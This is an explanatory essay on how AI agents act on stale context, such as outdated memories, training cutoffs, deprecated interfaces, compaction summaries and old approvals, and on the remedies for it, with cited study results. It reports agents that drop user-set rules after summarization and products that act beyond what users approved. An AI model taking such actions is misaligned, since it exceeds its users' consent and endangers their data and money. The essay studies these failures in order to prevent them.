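A storage program can reject a write at the last moment and leave the data unchanged, so the agent loses some work and tries again. A coding agent can therefore often plan on old information and rely on a version check to reject the result if that information is out of date. A robotaxi has to detect a closed freeway ramp before the last turn, because a barrier would leave it stopped on the ramp with traffic behind it, and a row of cones wouldn't even stop it.

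Software can also often undo a completed action if somebody prepared for it. With a saved copy of every earlier version, the colleague could have restored the database address in seconds. The agent had no usable copy of Gupta's files. Undoing an action can also come too late if another program has already read the wrong value and acted on it.

Some software actions, such as emailing a customer or paying money into a stranger's account, can't be usefully refused or reversed once they leave the agent's own system. The designer can sometimes make them reversible for a while, for example by holding each email for ten minutes before sending it. Without such a delay, the agent, much like the car before the ramp, has to check its premises before it acts.

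## Software agents: outdated memories, summaries and training knowledge

In March a coding agent saves a note for later sessions: "The staging database is safe to erase." A staging database is a copy that a team uses to test software before release. The note is true, because the team has just moved its testing elsewhere. In May a sales team starts keeping a customer's trial data there. In June a user asks the agent to free up disk space, and the runtime loads the note into the context.

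Unlike a settings file, the claim "safe to erase" has no version number to check. The agent inferred it from several facts, such as who was using the database and whether a backup existed, but the note records none of them. The note also lacks a date, a source and an expected lifetime for the claim.

Saved memories are one of four sources of stale context that lack a single moment of reading to check against:

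| Source | How it goes out of date | What could reveal it | Why the agent may not look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training knowledge | The world changes after the last training texts | Today's date, an error message, current documentation | The model produces an old answer as fluently as a current one |
| Saved memories | The fact changes between sessions | A conflicting record or a fresh lookup | The note already seems to answer the request |
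| Summaries of earlier work | Work continues, and the summary omits dates and conditions | The original messages or files | The runtime has removed the originals from the context |
| Approvals and instructions | The conditions under which the user agreed no longer hold | A difference between what the user approved and what the agent is about to do | A stored "yes" removes the reason to ask |

### Do models notice elapsed time?

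A language model receives only text. Unless the runtime adds timestamps, a message that arrives after ten seconds looks the same as one that arrives after ten weeks.

In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use timestamps. They built 1,864 conversations from 76 scenarios, ranging from stock prices to published regulations, and made three versions of each, with a short, medium or long gap before the user's last question. Human judges decided whether the agent should look the information up again or answer from the conversation. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which the judges were confident. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With timestamps, no model scored above 65 percent.

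Timestamps made most models look things up more often, whether or not they needed to. Models also looked things up more in longer conversations, which suggests that they treated the number of messages as a sign of age. Fewer than 4 percent of the written reasoning texts from the Qwen3 models contained a timestamp. A general reminder about elapsed time had little effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but few others. Training small open models on the judges' preferences produced large gains, so models seem able to learn when to look things up, but ordinary training hadn't taught them this.

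Newer agents still have trouble with time. *Words to World* (2026) includes 15 tasks in which an agent must act at the right moments in a simulated home that keeps changing as it works. It reports that Claude Opus 5 met every timing requirement on 10 of the tasks, and that OpenAI's Codex agent did so on 8 with each of two recent models. These tasks test scheduling more than whether an agent doubts old facts, so the scores aren't comparable with those of Cheng and colleagues.

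### Training knowledge after the cutoff

A model's *cutoff* is the date of the latest texts in its training data. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) gives GPT-5's reported cutoff as September 2024. OpenAI released the model in August 2025, so its newest training texts were already almost a year old.

Models are also poor judges of where their knowledge ends. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* found that what four models claimed to know about 2,226 facts didn't match what they could answer. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) describes a Google model with a documented cutoff of June 2025 that placed December 2024 in the future. An agent that searches only when the model reports a gap will therefore miss some gaps.

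A model may not use the current fact even when a search returns it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two experiments. In one, models stuck with the answer from their training in 47 percent of cases after the experimenters had swapped a name in a passage. In the other, models followed the passage 96 percent of the time when it was fluent and contradicted their training. The proposed explanation is that the evidence differed in quality, since a passage with a swapped name can be incoherent.

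*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text influences models least on facts that change over time or that people dispute. If so, supplied text is least effective at correcting models on the facts where they are most likely to need correction.

Making models more willing to accept new text solves only part of the problem, because a model that always prefers the supplied text will abandon facts that still hold. *Three Regimes* also describes a test in which GPT-5.2 answered 89.2 percent of questions correctly from training knowledge, but only 33.7 percent when the context contained a plausible conflicting claim.

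### Withdrawn programming interfaces

Outdated training knowledge is easy to measure in code. A program uses a library, which is code that others have written, by calling its functions. The names and inputs of those functions make up the library's *interface*. Before removing a function, maintainers often mark it as *deprecated*, meaning that it still works but programmers should switch to a replacement. Training data contains years of code for older versions, so a model may have seen the old function far more often than the new one.

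*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) cites a finding that 37.4 percent of the interface calls in code written by GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, were deprecated. Later tests are stricter. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) asks the model to write code for a specific library version, often an older one, and runs the result. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) gives the model the new documentation and measures separately whether the code uses the new interface and whether it runs. Here too, a model can update only partially, by calling the new function with the wrong inputs.

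*Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scored the same programs twice, once accepting deprecated functions and once rejecting them. With a method that added a memory to the model, the pass rate was 74.4 percent on the lenient test and 29.3 points lower on the strict one. With a method that retrieved documentation, the gap between the two tests was 3.7 points. Supplying the right documentation seems to reduce reliance on old functions, though it improved the code only moderately overall.

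Recent models also keep using commands that have stopped working during a task. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 called such commands an average of 2.33 times per task, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so 0.93 times. Adding a persistent memory reduced Gemini's average to 0.44 but raised the average for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2.38 to 2.76, perhaps because the memory preserved the old commands.

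A failed call gives the agent a cue, as when a company shuts down an online AI model and every request to it fails. *When the Model Retires* (2026) puts the usual notice before a shutdown at six months for OpenAI's generally available models, 60 days for Anthropic's and as little as two weeks for previews. A deprecated function may produce only a warning. Erasing the database in June would produce no error, because the command would succeed.

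### Memories that nobody has corrected

Research on whether assistants update their memories often starts from *LongMemEval* (2024), which tests knowledge updates as one of five abilities. In its knowledge-update questions, a user states a fact in one session and updates it in a later one, so the assistant only has to prefer the later statement.

The test by Chao and colleagues is harder because the user never says that the old fact has changed. A user who cycles to work, for instance, later mentions a broken leg. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model they evaluated, did well when asked directly whether an old fact still held, answering 92 percent of these questions correctly if the new evidence concerned the same attribute, such as where the user lives. But when the question took the old fact for granted, as in a request for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day, it corrected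 the mistake only 30 percent of the time. A request to clear "the unused staging database" would be difficult in the same way, because it assumes the database is still unused. GPT-5.4 averaged 15.7 percent across all question types. Both models date from early 2026, so current ones may do better.

Separate memory software often didn't help. LightMem, one system that Chao and colleagues examined, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5 percent of questions of these two types. But while storing new evidence, it flagged only 3.3 percent of the outdated entries it found as needing an update, so its memory kept both old and new facts.

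An outdated entry left in place can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) includes 74 questions for which the full context held both an old value and the current one. The model answered 11 of them correctly, compared with 71 when it received only the current fact.

In all these tests, the new information appears somewhere in the conversation, but nobody told the agent about the sales team. Ren and Zhang (2026) simulated this situation in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, using apps for payments, messages, music and notes. An agent did each task six times, and the experimenters secretly changed the underlying records after the third attempt. For instance, a phone number might now belong to someone else, so an agent relying on its memory would pay a stranger.

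On 700 tasks, an agent with an ordinary memory succeeded in 83.4 percent of later attempts when nothing had changed, but in only 18.4 percent after a change. An agent with no memory succeeded in 68.9 percent after a change. In 849 attempts at tasks that required an action, such as a payment, the agent with memory acted on the wrong target 143 times and the agent without memory did so once.

But an agent that discards all its memories loses their benefit. When nothing had changed, memory raised the success rate from 72.4 to 83.4 percent and cut the cost of each success by more than half.

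### What a summary leaves out

When a long task fills the context, the runtime has a model summarize the work so far, removes most of the original text and continues from the summary, a process called *context compaction*. A summary might preserve "the tests pass" but omit that the agent has made three edits since last running them. *RECAP* (2026) prints a typical summarization instruction, which lists progress, decisions, constraints, next steps and important data, but not when or where the agent learned each fact. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that the shortened context alone doesn't reveal the error, so the agent can't discover the omission by rereading the summary.

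Summaries also omit rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild programs under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In records of real user sessions, summaries omitted instructions about how to work or what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

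More frequent compaction barely changed the task scores of the two models with the largest contexts, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their own files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. A company that monitors only whether its agents finish their tasks could therefore miss the loss of the rules.

One safeguard is to store the user's rules outside the summary. RECAP is designed to keep the original task text at each compaction, which protects rules given at the start but not those the user adds later. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) proposes extracting the user's constraints and storing them separately. But a stored constraint can expire, and an undated copy of "don't touch the database until Friday" could keep blocking the agent long after that Friday.

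### Approvals that outlive their reasons

A user approves an action based on what it would do at the time. Suppose a user lets an agent run a cleanup script at any time, and a colleague later edits the script to also delete log files. The stored approval still lists the same script.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined 17 security advisories about approvals in agent products. In five, an approval stayed in force after a script, file path, configuration or policy changed. In the other 12, the product did more than the approval allowed, without any such change. The vendors had since fixed all 17 flaws. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) studied eight agents in commercial or public use and found that matching each action more precisely to its approval reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because time still passes between consent and action.

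Researchers have paid little attention to withdrawing old permissions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found that only 72 dealt with authority, and almost none offered a way to revoke a permission when conditions change or let it lapse with age.

*Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) takes a strict approach in which the user sees the exact action and its consequences, and a confirmation permits that action once. If either changes, the agent must ask again. This would catch the edited script, provided the software checks the script's contents as well as its name. It also means more interruptions, and people who receive too many requests may approve them without reading, or respond slowly, as Waymo's overloaded remote staff did in the blackout.

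### Dates and expiry times

Adding a date and source to each memory can greatly improve accuracy. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave small models an outdated note and the current value in the same prompt. Labeling both with their dates and sources raised accuracy from 37 to 90 percent for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 41 to 95 percent for one with 8 billion. Removing the outdated note raised both models to 100 percent, but this requires software that can already identify the outdated note.

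However, the models relied on the outdated note much more when it was misleadingly dated even one day later than the current value. This effect was stronger in the larger models, and in the hardest version of the test, the largest model chose the outdated value every time.

Memory software often rewrites its entries. *Supersede* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run background processes that reorganize users' memories. If such a process reworded a three-month-old database note and gave it a new date, the fact in it would look recent. The agent therefore needs the date when somebody last confirmed the fact.

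*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends four dates for each entry in an agent's memory: when the fact became true, when it stopped being true, when the agent recorded it and when a newer entry replaced it. Old entries stay available for questions about the past. But nobody can fill in the second date until they learn that the fact has changed, so these records can't reveal a change that has gone unnoticed.

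An expiry time tells an agent that a memory may be outdated even if no new information has arrived. It should depend on the kind of fact, but *Time is Not a Label* (2026) observes that existing memory systems treat "born in" and "president of" alike. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) estimates lifetimes from how often new values have replaced old ones. In its medical example, a blood pressure reading lasts 4 days, a treatment 98 days and a gene mutation 3,847 days.

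Ren and Zhang compared expiry times with direct checks in a longer test with changes at irregular times. The best expiry rule gave 70.1 percent success after a change, 19 percentage points less than a system that checked the stored facts and repaired those that had changed. A short expiry time also wasted model calls. When only irrelevant records had changed, an agent that discarded memories after two rounds needed 7.05 calls per task, compared with 0.94 for the checking system.

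### Links and fresh checks

Another remedy links each conclusion to the facts it rests on, so that a change to one fact triggers a review of every conclusion that depends on it. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a *truth maintenance system* that did this for formal statements. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply the idea to memories in ordinary language. For example, if a hotel sells out, their system also marks the travel recommendation that relied on that hotel.

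On 300 questions, PACMI answered 99 percent correctly, compared with 90 percent for the best alternative, but it made 400 additional model calls instead of 100. Most of the gain came from a separate check for questions that assumed an outdated fact. Without the step that follows the links, errors rose from 3 to 11, though this could be due to chance. Human annotators created the links, whereas a working agent would have to create its own. A simpler method that overwrote old memories answered 42 percent of questions about the past correctly, which is a good reason to mark old entries as outdated instead of replacing them.

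Links work only after a change has been reported. Ren and Zhang's system checks for changes itself. It stores each memory with a few facts that made the answer right, and ordinary code rechecks them before the agent uses the memory. After silent changes, the agent succeeded in 70.6 percent of attempts, slightly more than with no memory, at 26 percent lower cost per success. The agent acted on the wrong target once instead of 143 times. In 3,271 checks after irrelevant changes, the system never rejected a valid memory.

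People had written those checks for known types of task. Checks that a model wrote for unfamiliar tasks rejected 34 of 37 outdated memories. The checks for the other three left out a condition that mattered, which can happen with any list of premises.

Checking everything before every action can make an agent nearly useless. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, argue that the amount of checking should depend on the action. A remembered address may be good enough for routine documents but not for a valuable parcel. They compared six policies on 100 simulated tasks, each with correct and with outdated memories. The table shows the two extremes and the policy they propose:

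| Policy | Tasks completed | Safe actions carried out | Cases with a harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 35.5% | 100% | 19.0% |
| Check everything | 11.0% | 54.7% | 6.3% |
| Check according to the action | 28.0% | 70.5% | 7.9% |

The selective policy avoided most of the harm and completed far more tasks than checking everything did. However, it blocked nearly three in ten safe actions because it treated facts that were still true as unreliable.

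### The staging database in June

Here is what each remedy would require before the agent erases the database:

| Remedy | Check in June | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Date and source | The agent sees that a developer confirmed the note in March and considers whether that is recent enough | Nothing forces it to look further |
| Link to supporting facts | A recorded change to "no team uses this database" or "a backup exists" reopens the note | Nobody recorded the sales team's arrival |
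| Expiry time of one day | The note counts as unknown, so the agent must establish it again | On the day of the note, a new user could go unnoticed |
| Fresh lookup before erasing | A program lists recent activity, tests the backup and confirms that this is the staging database | Data that nobody has touched for weeks may look abandoned |
| Reconfirmation | The owner sees the database's name and latest activity, and approves one erasure | The owner may not know about the sales team |

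The remedies work best together. The program uses the links to determine what to look up, and the owner can then base a decision on the result rather than on the request for approval alone.

Suppose that after three months there is a 40 percent chance that the note is false, and that a lookup gives the wrong answer one time in 20. Wrongly erasing the database counts as a loss of 10,000, and leaving it alone counts as a loss of 100 for the disk space. If the lookup finds no sign of use, the chance that the note is false drops to about 3.4 percent. Erasing would still have an expected loss of about 340, so the agent should leave the database alone. If the owner, who is also wrong one time in 20, then confirms that the database is unused, the chance drops to about 0.2 percent and the expected loss to about 18, so the agent can erase it.

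That calculation assumes the owner's answer is independent of the lookup. If the owner approves after only glancing at the same activity list, the approval adds almost no evidence, and the agent should still leave the database alone.
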